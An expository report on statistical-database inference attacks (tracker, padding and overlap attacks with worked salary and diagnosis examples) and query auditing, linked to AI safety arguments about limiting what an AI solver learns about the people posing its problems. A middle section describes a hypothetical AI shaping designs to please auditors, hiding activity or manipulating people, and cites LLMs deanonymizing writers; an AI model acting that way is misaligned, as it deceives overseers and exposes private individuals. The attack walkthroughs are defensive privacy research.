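# Query Auditing, Privacy Budgets and the Limits on What an AI Solver Can Infer About the People Who Pose Its Problems

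## The problem: harmless questions that add up

A statistical database holds records about people and gives out counts, totals and averages over groups, while its operators try to keep each person's entry hidden. Census agencies publish figures of this kind, and a hospital may let its administrators see summaries of patient files that only the doctors can open. But a user can combine several harmless answers to work out a fact about one person that no single answer contained. Computer scientists have studied this problem since about 1970, and much of what they learned is relevant to the newer question of how much an AI system can find out about the people who bring it problems to solve.

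Denning and Schlorer's *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983) gives a simple example. An electrical engineering department has one female professor, and someone publishes the total salary of all its professors and the total for the men. Anyone can subtract the second total from the first to get her salary. To use invented figures, if all eleven professors earn $1,210,000 in total and the ten men earn $1,090,000, she earns $120,000.

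Averages can expose one person's data as well as totals can. In *Inference Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, Ross Anderson recalls that his laboratory once had only one woman among its full professors, so asking for the average salary of all professors and the average salary of male professors would have revealed hers. If *n* professors earn *a* on average and the *n* − 1 men earn *m* on average, her salary is *na* − (*n* − 1)*m*, and anyone can find *n* by counting names on the staff page.

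Both published figures are correct, and unless the department is very small, each covers a fair number of people. Encrypting the records would not prevent the leak, because it comes from the answers the database is designed to give.

### Records, queries and compromise

A **record** is one person's row of values, such as sex, rank, degree and salary. A **query** is a request for a statistic over the records that meet some condition, and the **answer** is the number returned, either exact or deliberately blurred. The model that Denning and Schlorer use leaves out names, so nobody can ask for John Doe. This gives limited protection, because a condition such as "female and professor" can single out one person just as a name does.

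The older literature calls a successful attack of this kind a **compromise**. Denning and Schlorer say it occurs when a user can infer a previously unknown sensitive statistic about an identifiable individual. The inference may be exact or approximate. It may also be negative, as when a published count of zero shows that nobody in the database, including a given person, has both of two particular traits.

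They illustrate this with a table of 165 people, sorted by one attribute into four rows and by another into five columns. One cell in the fourth column holds a single person. A publisher might blank that cell and leave the rest of the column, which reads 7, 27 and 3, with a total of 38. A reader can then work out the missing entry, since 38 − 7 − 27 − 3 = 1. Every published total is in effect an equation, and a reader with enough equations can solve for the hidden entries.

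Finding a lone person in a table of counts does not usually compromise that person's privacy by itself, because the reader had to know the person's two traits to find the right cell. But the reader can then learn the person's salary by repeating the subtraction on a salary table with the same layout, or learn a third trait by adding it to the table of counts.

Since no single answer gives the professor away, whoever wants to protect her has to look at the whole exchange. In 2006 Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, wrote it as a list

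*t* = [*Q*₁, *a*₁, *Q*₂, *a*₂, …, *Q*ₙ, *a*ₙ]

of questions and answers and called it a **transcript**. The word here covers everything an observer sees over a series of interactions, including refusals and feedback, because a refusal can be informative too.

Queries are **adaptive** when the asker uses the answers so far to choose the next one, so that *Q*₃ depends on *a*₁ and *a*₂. In an innocent example from Dwork and colleagues, an analyst asks how many people fall into each of several regions, then asks for a finer breakdown of the crowded ones. An attacker does the same with a target in mind. Anderson describes someone who asks for the number of two-person households earning between $50,000 and $55,000, then for the share of them headed by a man in his early forties, then for those whose children have left home, and so on until only one household is left.

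A yes-or-no fact that splits the remaining candidates evenly provides one bit of information. *Inference Control* gives 33 as the number of bits needed to identify a person, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, roughly the population of the world. Eight such facts are enough to identify someone in the table of 165 people.

Rejecting questions about very small groups does not solve the problem, because an attacker can pad a small group with extra people and then subtract them (such queries are called trackers). Denning and Schlorer report that in most studies up to the late 1970s, every control the researchers could think of seemed easy to get around, blocked useful statistics, or took too much computation. By 1983 they were more hopeful, and thought that simple restrictions combined with a little noise could give acceptable protection for many purposes.

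### A solver that knows little about people

Some researchers who work on the safety of advanced AI arrived at a related goal through different reasoning. They would like a powerful system to know as little as possible about human beings. In this report, a **solver** is an AI system that receives problems and returns solutions, and a **poser** is a person who gives it a problem.

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant set out the case in their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*. They use "human model" to mean whatever a system has learned about how people think, what they want or what they will approve of. Suppose engineers have built a very capable system and want it to design a new city's mass transit network. They are not certain that it is safe, so they first test it on made-up city data. The designs look good and come with sensible arguments and metrics. Should the engineers now trust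 the system with the real city?

If the system has a lot of information about transit and none about people, a design that looks good probably looks good because it is good. If the system also has an accurate picture of its judges, the design may look good because it matches what they like. It can do that without being good wherever an impressive bad design is easier to produce than a sound one. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with an exam. A student's score reflects knowledge of the material if the student studied the material, but if the student studied past papers, a higher score increasingly reflects skill at passing the test.

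They call what the engineers need an independent audit, and they express the loss of independence as **mutual information**. For two uncertain quantities *X* and *Y* this is

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*),

where *H*(*X*) measures the uncertainty about *X* and *H*(*X* | *Y*) the uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen *Y*. When *X* is the system's output and *Y* is the judgement of the auditors, a human model pushes the quantity up, and the auditors' approval is then weaker evidence that the design is any good.

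Keeping a system ignorant of people does not entirely remove the problem. When engineers throw out bad designs and rebuild the system, they also select for designs whose flaws they miss. But this selection happens once per round of debugging, whereas a system with a model of humans can aim for approval every time it searches for an answer. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore think the second case is much worse.

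Their other main argument is that a good psychological model of people makes it much easier to hide an activity from them or talk them into something, because the model predicts which mistakes they are likely to make and which loopholes they will overlook. Ordinary programming errors also become more dangerous. If a bug leaves a system pursuing the wrong goal without limit, Kumar and Garrabrant would rather the goal concerned abstract puzzles than human preferences, because a flipped sign could make the system work against those preferences.

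All this rests on thought experiments, and the authors do not present it as decisive. They also list drawbacks. A system that models nobody is hard to use, because someone has to turn a loose human wish into a specification that does not mention humans. Oversight also makes it harder to keep the system from learning about people, because those who correct how it reasons, and not just its results, teach it something about themselves with each correction.

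In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even tasks that seem to have nothing to do with people "leak at least a little information about their origins in human motivations". A problem about a transit system can hardly avoid describing its human passengers. A pure puzzle still carries traces of its designer, especially if the designer tuned it to stand in for some human concern. Kumar and Garrabrant do not estimate how much a puzzle leaks, or ask how the leaks from a thousand puzzles would add up.

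Other alignment researchers distrust the whole strategy. If a system's good behaviour depends on a fixed set of facts staying hidden from it, this resembles what security engineers call security through obscurity, where protection fails once someone works out how it is made. Here the system itself might work out the hidden facts, and its ability to do so keeps improving. Some leakage looks unavoidable, because an observer can learn something about how people reason from anything they make. A moderate amount might do no harm, but nobody has a principled way to set the threshold.

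Measuring how much a solver knows about people in general is also a badly posed problem, because mutual information is defined only for quantities that could have turned out otherwise, and nobody can retrain the same system in a world where human nature is different. The question is better posed for a particular person, because one can compare what the solver would see with that person's data unchanged and with it altered. The formal guarantee called differential privacy rests on that comparison. A limit of this kind could therefore address only part of what worries Kumar and Garrabrant, since it would cover knowledge about the individuals who pose the problems but not knowledge of people in general.

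### When the person asking is the one exposed

The professor's case and the transit designer's case have the same structure, with the roles reversed. In a statistical database, the person asking is the adversary, and the answers leak private information. With a solver, the people asking are the ones to protect, because their problems and feedback leak information about them to the solver.

| | Statistical database | AI solver |
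|---|---|---|
| Whose secrets need protecting | The people in the records | The posers |
| Who asks | The adversary | The posers |
| What leaks | Answers and refusals | Problems and feedback |
| Who observes | The party that asks | The party that answers |
| Who could limit the leak | The server that holds the records | A gateway between posers and solver |

The **gateway** in the last row is a trusted program that decides what the solver gets to see.

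The same subtraction works when a solver is learning about the person who poses the problems. Suppose on Monday a poser asks a solver to plan a shared budget for four flatmates with a joint income of $15,000 a month. On Thursday the same poser, who is about to move out, asks for a new plan for the other three, who earn $11,200 together. The solver can now work out that the poser earns $3,800. If the poser rejects the first plan because it leaves nothing for clinic visits, the transcript also contains that objection.

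In August 2006 the internet company AOL released a large set of its users' search queries with numbers in place of names. *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (Schneier, 2006) quotes the *New York Times* on how its reporters identified user No. 4417749. The user had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for several people with the last name Arnold, and for homes sold in a particular subdivision. Together, these searches led the reporters to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed they were hers.

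That took reporters some legwork, which language models can now do. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues had an AI agent re-identify pseudonymous people with high precision from their online profiles and conversations. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that style alone can be enough to identify a writer with a large published output, and that Claude Opus 4.7 named the journalist Kelsey Piper from unpublished 150-word snippets. Withholding the secret itself doesn't help much either. *InferPriv* (2026) tested assistants that write messages for a user. GPT-6.1-Sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash never stated the protected facts outright, but a recipient with one guess per reply could infer them at rates of 21.0% and 13.0%, respectively.

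Cryptographers noticed the reversal long before AI solvers existed. In *Private Information Retrieval* (1998), Chor, Goldreich and colleagues observed that much research had gone into protecting databases from a "curious" user but that, surprisingly, no methods existed to protect the user from a curious database operator. An investor looking up a stock might not want the operator to know which one. They showed that if there is a single database and secrecy must be perfect, the investor can do essentially no better than download all of it.

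Hiding a query is easier when two separate servers hold copies of the database. Suppose the user wants bit *i* out of *n*. The user sends the first server a random set *S* of positions, and sends the second server the same set with *i* added if it was absent or removed if it was present. Each server reports whether the bits at the positions it received add up to an odd or an even number. The two reports differ exactly when bit *i* is 1, yet each server has seen only a random set. The method works only if the servers don't share what they received.

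*On Hiding Information from an Oracle*, which Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian first presented in 1987, introduced a setting closer to problem-solving than looking up a stored bit is. One player wants the value *f*(*x*) but lacks the power to compute it. A stronger player will compute *f* for any input. The weaker player wants to disguise *x* as another input *y*, send *y*, and recover *f*(*x*) from *f*(*y*) without letting the stronger player infer *x*.

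This is possible for some functions, but the main result was negative. As *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990) summarises it, if *f* is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check), an asker with ordinary computing power cannot hide everything about *x* except its size, unless a widely held assumption of complexity theory is false. With two solvers that never collude, the asker can hide that much for any function with a yes-or-no value. With a single solver, perfect disguise fails on a class of problems that people would very much like help with. Cryptography offers weaker disguises that hold against an observer with limited computing power, but relying on them again means betting on what a capable system will be unable to work out.

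The remaining option is to let some information through and keep count of it. Dwork and colleagues proposed this for databases. They set a limit on total privacy loss in advance, which they call a "privacy budget", and count each answer against it. Their guarantee holds against an observer with any amount of prior knowledge, so to that extent it avoids the complaint about obscurity. A gateway might do the same for a solver, counting each problem and each piece of feedback against the limit for the person it came from, and stopping or altering what it passes on once that limit is reached. It is unclear whether this can limit what the solver infers about the people who pose its problems and still leave it problems worth solving. A database answer can remain useful after a small alteration, as when a headcount is off by three, but changing even one coefficient in an equation produces a different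 problem.

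## Limits on query size and how trackers defeat them

The total salary of a one-person group is that person's salary, so an obvious first defence is to refuse questions about very small groups. The operators pick a number *k*, and the database answers a query only if at least *k* records match. Researchers call the matching records the query set and this defence **query-set-size control**.

A limit on query size blocks a simple attack that Lance Hoffman and W. F. Miller published in 1970. Denning, Denning and Schwartz demonstrate the attack in *The Tracker* (1979), using an invented college with 12 employees.

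| Name | Sex | Department | Position | Salary | Political contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | M | Computer science | Professor | $20,000 | $50 |
| Baker | M | Mathematics | Professor | $15,000 | $100 |
| Cook | F | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 | $200 |
| Dodd | F | Computer science | Professor | $15,000 | $50 |
| Engel | M | Statistics | Professor | $18,000 | $0 |
| Flynn | F | Statistics | Professor | $22,000 | $150 |
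| Grady | M | Computer science | Administrator | $10,000 | $20 |
| Hayes | M | Mathematics | Professor | $18,000 | $500 |
| Irons | F | Computer science | Student | $3,000 | $10 |
| Jones | M | Statistics | Administrator | $20,000 | $15 |
| Knapp | F | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 | $100 |
| Lord | M | Computer science | Student | $3,000 | $0 |

Users cannot see this table or search it by name. But suppose an attacker knows that Dodd is a woman and a professor of computer science. The attacker asks how many female computer science professors there are, and the answer is 1, so any further question with that condition is about Dodd. The attacker then asks how many female computer science professors earn $15,000. The answer is again 1, so Dodd earns $15,000. If it had been 0, the attacker would have tried another figure.

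With *k* = 2, the database refuses both questions. But the lower limit is useless without an upper one. The 12 employees earn $194,000 in total, and the 11 who are not female computer science professors earn $179,000, so Dodd's salary is the difference, $15,000. The operators must therefore also refuse any query that matches more than *n* − *k* of the *n* records. In this example, the database answers only queries that match between 2 and 10 people.

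Queries within the size limits can still reveal individual salaries. One count shows that two women work in mathematics, and a second shows that two women in mathematics earn $25,000. Together, the counts reveal that Cook and Knapp each earn $25,000. Hoffman and Miller had already pointed out that an attacker does not need to single anyone out if everyone in the group has the same trait.

### A tracker for one person

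In 1975 Jan Schlorer found a way to get at Dodd's record without breaking either limit. The abstract of his *Identification and Retrieval of Personal Records from a Statistical Data Bank* calls the technique "resistant to conventional output restrictions". The technique requires only a query language with AND and at least one of OR and NOT.

The attacker splits what is known about the target into two parts. For Dodd, let *A* be "female" and *B* be "professor of computer science". Neither of these two queries is forbidden:

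- The total salary of all women, which covers 5 people, is $90,000.
- The total salary of all women who are not computer science professors, which covers 4 people, is $75,000.

Dodd's salary is $90,000 − $75,000 = $15,000. The same subtraction with counts, 5 − 4 = 1, confirms that she is the only person who fits the description.

In general, if *C* is the condition "*A* and *B*" that picks out the target, the attacker forms *T*, "*A* and not *B*", and computes

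*q*(*C*) = *q*(*A*) − *q*(*T*),

where *q* is any count or total. Denning and colleagues call *T* an **individual tracker**, because it helps the attacker track down more facts about one person. Schlorer's own version used only counts, so the attacker had to guess Dodd's salary repeatedly until a count went up by one. Denning and colleagues credit the quicker version with totals to another researcher, Palme. If one of the groups is too small for the database to answer, the attacker can add the same unrelated people to both, and they cancel out in the subtraction.

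The method depends on knowing enough about the target. Someone who knows only that Dodd is a woman in computer science can find out that one of the two women there earns $15,000, but not whether it is Dodd or Irons.

### One tracker for the whole database

An attacker has to build a new individual tracker for each victim, but Denning and colleagues showed that a single condition can work against everyone in the database. A **general tracker** is any condition *T* that matches at least 2*k* and at most *n* − 2*k* records. With 12 records and *k* = 2, *T* must match between 4 and 8 people. Seven employees are men, so "male" is a general tracker.

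The attacker first needs the total for the whole database, which the upper limit forbids anyone to ask for directly. But the men's total is $104,000 and the women's is $90,000, so the overall total is $194,000. The attacker then pads Dodd's one-person group, first with all the men and then with everyone who is not a man:

- Dodd and all the men, 8 people, earn $119,000.
- Dodd and all the women, 5 people because she is one of them, earn $90,000.

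Everyone in the college appears in one of these two groups, and Dodd appears in both. Adding the two totals and subtracting the overall total therefore leaves her salary:

$119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000.

Written for any condition *C* that matches too few records, with *Q* = *q*(*T*) + *q*(not *T*), the padding identity is

*q*(*C*) = *q*(*C* or *T*) + *q*(*C* or not *T*) − *Q*.

The limits on the size of *T* guarantee that the database will answer both padded queries. *T* matches at least 2*k* records, so "*C* or *T*" does too. *T* matches at most *n* − 2*k* records and *C* adds fewer than *k*, so "*C* or *T*" matches fewer than *n* − *k*. "Not *T*" also matches between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* records, so the same reasoning covers the other padded query.

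That method works for every group that is too small. If a group is too large, the people outside it form a group that is too small, so the attacker works out their figure and subtracts it from *Q*. For example, 11 of the 12 employees are men or professors, and the database will not give their total contributions. Irons is the only employee who is neither. All 12 employees gave a total of $1,195, and padding shows that Irons gave $10, so the other 11 gave $1,185. Once the attacker has *Q*, answering any forbidden query takes at most four permitted ones.

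The padding can be a large group with no connection to the target. In a hospital example from Adam and Wortmann (1989), an attacker counts the women in the database, and then counts the women plus any 42-year-old men who work for company ABC. If the count goes up by one, there is exactly one such man. The attacker then repeats the second count but includes the man only if he has a diagnosis of schizophrenia. If the count is still one higher than the number of women, the man has the diagnosis.

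### How common trackers are

Raising *k* narrows the range of permitted queries, and a general tracker can exist only if *k* is at most a quarter of *n*. When *k* is at most a third of *n*, an attacker can still use a pair of conditions that Denning and colleagues call a double tracker. In their example, *k* = 4, so the database answers only queries about 4 to 8 of the 12 employees. The four mathematicians gave $900 in political contributions, and the mathematicians and Dodd together gave $950, so Dodd gave $50. The second condition, "professor", is needed when the target group includes mathematicians, because subtracting the mathematicians' total also removes the contributions of those in the target group.

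Raising the limit does not make the records safe. Adam and Wortmann note that tracker attacks can succeed with *k* close to half of *n*, and if *k* were more than half of *n*, the database would answer no queries.

Most databases contain a general tracker. Denning and colleagues proved that one must exist if *n* is at least 4*k* and the query language can sort the records into at least 2*k* + 1 classes. The proof starts by choosing 4*k* records, with at least one from every class. One can always divide the classes into two groups with exactly 2*k* of the chosen records in each. A condition that matches all the classes in one group then matches at least 2*k* records and leaves out at least 2*k*, which makes it a general tracker.

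With *k* = 2, five classes are enough for a tracker, and the salary column alone has seven different values. A database with more varied people is more useful to researchers but also more likely to have a tracker. A database without one may still be unsafe, because the padding identity can still work for particular targets.

Trackers seem easy to find. In a medical database that Schlorer studied, ten or fewer characteristics were enough to single out 98 of 100 randomly chosen records. An attacker who knows ten such facts about someone can try every way of dividing those facts into two parts with at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 queries. Schlorer also calculated that often more than 99 percent of possible query sets qualify as general trackers, so an attacker could find one by guessing. This calculation assumes that the values in a category are equally common, which is rarely true, and Denning and colleagues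 acknowledge that nobody had made a definitive study of real databases. Still, an attacker needs only one tracker and can keep trying.

### Limits on overlap between queries

All these attacks compare groups that share many people. The two groups of women that revealed Dodd's salary have four members in common. The operators could therefore refuse any query that shares more than *r* records with an earlier one, a rule known as **overlap control**. In *Secure Databases*, Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979) worked out how much protection this gives.

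In their model, each query asks for the sum of exactly *k* values, and the user may choose any *k* records. Without a limit on overlap, a user who already knows one person's value needs only two queries. The first covers that person and *k* − 1 others, the second covers the target and the same *k* − 1 others, and the difference between the sums gives the target's value. With the limit in place, a user who knows nobody's value in advance needs at least

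1 + (*k* − 1)/*r*

queries. To isolate one value, the user has to cancel out all the others, so every other person in the first query must appear again in a later one. There are *k* − 1 of them, and each later query can repeat at most *r*. A user who already knows *l* of the values has fewer people to cancel, and the minimum drops to 1 + (*k* − *l* − 1)/*r*.

If each query covers 100 people and no two queries share more than one person, an attacker needs at least 100 queries and a database of at least 5,050 people. But if two queries may share up to ten people, the minimum number of queries falls to 11.

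Dobkin and colleagues also describe an attack that succeeds under the strictest useful limit, *r* = 1, with 2*k* − 1 queries. Suppose *k* = 3 and the target is Dodd, from the college example. The attacker arranges six other employees in a grid of two rows and three columns and asks for the total of each row. Then, for each column, the attacker asks for the total of its two people plus Dodd.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Row total |
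|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Adams | Baker | Cook | $60,000 |
| Row 2 | Engel | Flynn | Grady | $50,000 |
| Column total with Dodd | $53,000 | $52,000 | $50,000 | |

Each query covers three people, and no two queries share more than one person. The column queries add up to $155,000 and the row queries to $110,000. Subtracting the row total from the column total cancels out the six people in the grid and leaves $45,000, which is three times Dodd's salary.

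Limiting users to medians would not help much. Dobkin and colleagues show that someone who can ask only for the median of *k* distinct values, with no limit on how much the queries overlap, can determine an entry in at most 3(*k* + 1)/2 + 2 queries.

Overlap control protects people if the operators also limit the number of queries. In the example with 100 people per query and an overlap of at most one, a user with no inside knowledge could safely ask 99 questions and would then have to stop permanently. But several users can each stay within the limit and pool their answers. Adam and Wortmann consider the minimum number of queries needed for an attack too low at typical settings to hinder attackers in practice. They also point out that the database has to compare each new query with all the user's earlier ones, record by record.

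The harm to honest users is worse. Researchers often compare a group with part of itself, such as all patients with those who had a particular treatment, and overlap control forbids this. If the database in the college example allowed an overlap of one and had already given the total for men, it would have to refuse the total for professors, because four of the men are professors. A published total for all 12 employees would rule out almost every other query. Denning and Schlorer conclude that overlap control loses so much information that it has "no practical interest".

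### Why separate checks fail

In *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries* (1980), Dorothy Denning attributes all these attacks to the user's ability to choose exactly which records each query covers. Size limits leave that ability almost intact. They apply to each query separately, and someone studying equal pay could reasonably request either of the two totals that revealed Dodd's salary, so no test of either query alone can distinguish the attacker from the researcher.

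Overlap control compares each new query with earlier ones, but only one at a time. In the grid attack, every pair of queries passes the test, and it takes all five answers to find Dodd's salary. A gateway that checked each of a poser's problems separately would have the same weakness and let both of the flatmates' budgets through.

Denning and colleagues concluded that a database cannot keep individual records completely secret and also give exact statistics for any group a user names. Operators must either check each new query against all their previous answers combined or add noise to the answers.

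## Auditing the history of queries

An **auditor** is a program that logs each user's queries and checks each new one against those it has already answered. If another answer would let the user work out the value recorded for any individual, the auditor refuses. Otherwise it gives the exact answer, which Adam and Wortmann's *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* counts as an advantage over adding noise.

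This is **online auditing**, in which the auditor decides on each query as it arrives. In **offline auditing**, the auditor receives a finished list of queries with their true answers and determines whether a breach has already happened. An offline auditor can be used online by running it on the log plus each new query and refusing the query if it finds a breach, but for some kinds of query this leaks the facts the auditor is meant to protect.

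### Sums as rows of a matrix

Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ be the salaries of Adams, Baker and Cook from the college example. Suppose a user finds conditions that pick out each pair of them and asks for each pair's total salary. Each query becomes a row of a matrix, with a 1 for everyone it includes and a 0 for everyone it leaves out.

| Query | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | $35,000 |
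| *x*₂ + *x*₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 | $40,000 |
| *x*₁ + *x*₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 | $45,000 |

The user can add, subtract and rescale these rows while doing the same to the answers. The **row space** is the set of all rows that can result. If it contains (1, 0, 0), the user can work out Adams's salary, and here it does:

½ [(1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 1) − (0, 1, 1)] = (1, 0, 0).

Adams therefore earns ½ ($35,000 + $45,000 − $40,000) = $20,000.

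The first two totals alone expose nobody. Any combination of their rows has the form (*a*, *a* + *b*, *b*), which can never have exactly one non-zero entry. Adams and Cook could each earn $1,000 more and Baker $1,000 less without changing either total. In general, if the row space does not contain the row that picks out a person, one can change that person's value and adjust other people's so that every answer stays the same. The test therefore catches every exact disclosure, provided the values could be any real numbers.

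An auditor would release the first two totals and refuse the third. Overlap control would allow all three, even at its strictest useful setting, because no two of the queries share more than one person.

### Audit Expert

The best-known auditor of this kind is Audit Expert, which Chin and Ozsoyoglu (1982) introduced in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases*. It stores the matrix in a simplified form that makes an exposed value easy to spot. In the example, the first two rows simplify to (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 1). When the third query arrives, the auditor subtracts the first simplified row from (1, 0, 1) and gets (0, 0, 2). The only non-zero entry is Cook's, so answering the query would reveal Cook's salary, which could then be used to work out the other two.

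The auditor does not need to store every query. If a new row is a combination of the stored ones, the user could already have worked out the answer, so the auditor can give it safely and store nothing new. With *n* people, *n* independent rows would determine everyone's value, so the matrix never has more than *n* − 1 rows. The college could therefore answer at most 11 independent questions about its 12 employees' salaries, however long the database stayed open.

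*Auditing Interval-Based Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2002) reports that, for *n* records, checking a new query takes time at most proportional to *n*², and checking *m* queries takes time proportional to *mn*². With a million records, one check could take about a trillion steps, and the matrix could have almost a trillion entries. For this reason, Adam and Wortmann consider the method suitable only for small databases. They report a faster version for users who can ask only about consecutive records in a fixed order, such as everyone between two employee numbers. Each check takes time proportional to *n*, as long as there have been fewer than *n* queries.

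The number of unknowns, *n*, also tends to grow. If Baker gets a raise, his new salary is a new unknown, and the old one still needs protection because anyone who learned it could make a good guess at the new one. *Auditing user queries in dynamic statistical databases* (Shieh and Lin, 1999) notes that the scheme prohibits updates because they would make its time and storage requirements infinite.

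The order of the queries matters too. Once the auditor has given the total for Adams and Baker, it can never give the total for all three, because the difference is Cook's salary. An online auditor answers queries as they arrive, so a trivial query can block an important one. Choosing a good set of queries in advance is also difficult. Chin and Ozsoyoglu showed that releasing as much harmless information as possible is an NP-complete problem, which means nobody knows an efficient general method for it. Even so, *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise* favours running Audit Expert in a static mode rather than query by query, because this takes much less time and storage and works for large databases.

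### Values with known limits

Audit Expert assumes that a value could be any number, but salaries cannot be negative, and a diagnosis is either present or absent. A user who knows such limits can learn more from the same answers.

Li and colleagues give an example with sales figures. Models A and C together sold 200, and models A and B together sold 4,200. The equations alone determine none of the three figures. But sales cannot be negative, so model A sold at most 200 and model B sold between 4,000 and 4,200. A competitor could therefore work out model B's sales to within 5 percent, but Audit Expert would report that nothing had leaked.

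With yes-or-no data, the limits can reveal a value exactly. Shmatikov, in the lecture *Query Auditing*, gives three sums:

*x* + *y* + *w* = 1, *y* + *z* = 1, *x* + *z* = 1.

Suppose each letter stands for a patient and equals 1 if the patient has a certain disease and 0 if not. The last two equations show that *x* and *y* are equal. If both were 1, the first sum would be at least 2, so both are 0, and *w* and *z* must be 1. The three counts therefore reveal all four diagnoses. If the values could be any real numbers, none of them could be determined, because adding any amount to *x* and *y*, subtracting it from *z*, and subtracting twice as much from *w* would leave the sums unchanged.

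Detecting such leaks can take an enormous amount of computation. In *Auditing Boolean Attributes* (2000), Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan studied the problem of an auditor who knows the sums of various groups of 0/1 variables and must decide whether those sums determine the value of any variable. Jonsson and Krokhin report in *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* (2008) that this problem is coNP-complete, so no efficient method can handle every case unless all problems whose solutions are quick to check are also quick to solve.

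Jonsson and Krokhin derive this from a puzzle already known to be hard. The player is given many overlapping groups of three switches and has to turn some on so that every group has exactly one switch on. To turn the puzzle into an audit, let each switch be a patient, add the same extra patient, Ann, to every group, and suppose that a hospital reports one case of a disease in each group of four. Either Ann is ill and all the others are well, or Ann is well and the patients who are ill match the switches that solve the puzzle. If the puzzle has no solution, anyone who sees the counts can work out that Ann is ill, so an auditor cannot tell whether the counts expose her without finding out whether the puzzle can be solved.

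Numbers that can vary continuously between known limits are easier to audit. The auditor can find the range in which each person's value must lie by using linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value that linear constraints allow. Li and colleagues put the running time at *mn*^5.5, compared with *mn*² for Audit Expert. Ignoring constant factors, that is ten million times as much work for a database of 100 records. *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* describes a faster method, which adjusts the existing ranges after each query instead of solving the whole problem again.

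These results apply to the worst case, and Li and colleagues point out that standard software could already solve many whole-number problems with hundreds or thousands of variables. But this helps attackers more than auditors, because an attacker can devote a computer to one set of answers, while the auditor has to check every user's answers.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proposed a quicker rule for yes-or-no data, though it sometimes blocks harmless queries. As Shmatikov explains it, the auditor checks whether each patient has a counterpart, someone with the opposite diagnosis who appears in exactly the same queries. If everyone does, the answers reveal nobody's diagnosis, because swapping the diagnoses of a patient and their counterpart would leave every count unchanged.

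### What a refusal reveals

The counterpart rule depends on the patients' true diagnoses, so its refusals can reveal them. Suppose a user asks how many of patients 1 and 2 have the disease. The query includes no other patients, so each can only have the other as a counterpart, and the auditor answers only if their diagnoses differ. If the rest of the database contains both ill and well patients, a refusal reveals that patients 1 and 2 have the same diagnosis.

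The user then asks how many of patients 1, 2 and 3 have the disease. An auditor that logs only the queries it has answered would classify the answer "1" as safe, since any of the three could be the patient who has it. But the user knows that patients 1 and 2 have the same disease status, so patient 3 must be the one who is ill.

Auditors for yes-or-no data can hardly avoid looking at the true values. If a group of two patients has two cases, both patients are ill, and a count for any other group could expose its members in the same way. An auditor that didn't check the true values would have to refuse every count to rule out exposure.

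The same thing can happen with ordinary numbers. In an example that Shmatikov credits to Kobbi Nissim, a user asks for the sum of *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ and learns that it is 15. The user then asks for the largest of the three, and the auditor refuses to answer. The maximum cannot be below 5, because the three numbers add up to 15. If it were above 5, the auditor could have answered without revealing which number was the largest or what the other two were. The maximum must therefore be exactly 5, so the user can infer from the refusal that all three numbers are 5.

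Another of Nissim's examples uses values between 0 and 100, such as test scores. Suppose the auditor refuses any answer that would place a score within a range of one point. A user asks for the sum of *d*₁ and *d*₂, and the auditor refuses, so the user learns that both scores are between 0 and 1 or both are between 99 and 100. The user then asks for the sum of *d*₂ and *d*₃. The auditor answers 50, because that answer alone would only place each score between 0 and 50. But it also rules out a *d*₂ near 100, so the user can conclude that *d*₁ and *d*₂ are between 0 and 1 and *d*₃ is between 49 and 50.

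Kenthapadi writes in the Stanford thesis *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy* that earlier work overlooked this problem, and that attackers could use some of the proposed auditors to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in a database.

### Simulatable auditing

In *Denials leak information* (2013), the journal version of a 2005 conference paper, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim describe how an auditor can refuse queries without revealing anything new about the data. They call an auditor **simulatable** if someone who knows only the past queries, the past answers and the new query could predict whether it will refuse. The auditor must decide without consulting the data or the true answer to the new query. Since the user could already have predicted the decision, a refusal tells them nothing new about the data.

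Such an auditor considers every answer consistent with the history and refuses if any of them would expose someone, whatever the true answer is. After giving the sum of three numbers as 15, it would always refuse to give their maximum, because a maximum of 5 would reveal that all three are 5. It would also refuse if the numbers were 3, 4 and 8, so the user would learn nothing from the refusal. However, the auditor also withholds the answer in the many cases where giving it would do no harm.

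Audit Expert already meets this condition. It uses only the set of people each query includes, not the answers, so any user could carry out the same row operations and predict its refusals.

Queries for a maximum take more work to audit, because whether they expose someone depends on the answers. Suppose the larger of *x*₁ and *x*₂ is 9 and the larger of *x*₁ and *x*₃ is 4. The second answer shows that *x*₁ is at most 4, so *x*₂ must be 9. In general, the smallest answer among the queries that include a person is an upper limit on that person's value. If only one person in a query has a limit as high as the query's answer, that person's value must equal the answer.

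A simulatable auditor that has already given the 9 must therefore refuse the second query, since any answer below 9 would expose *x*₂. It can cover the infinitely many possible answers by testing each earlier answer and one value in every gap between or beyond them, because only a new answer's rank against the earlier ones matters. Kenthapadi and colleagues showed that this protects against exact disclosure.

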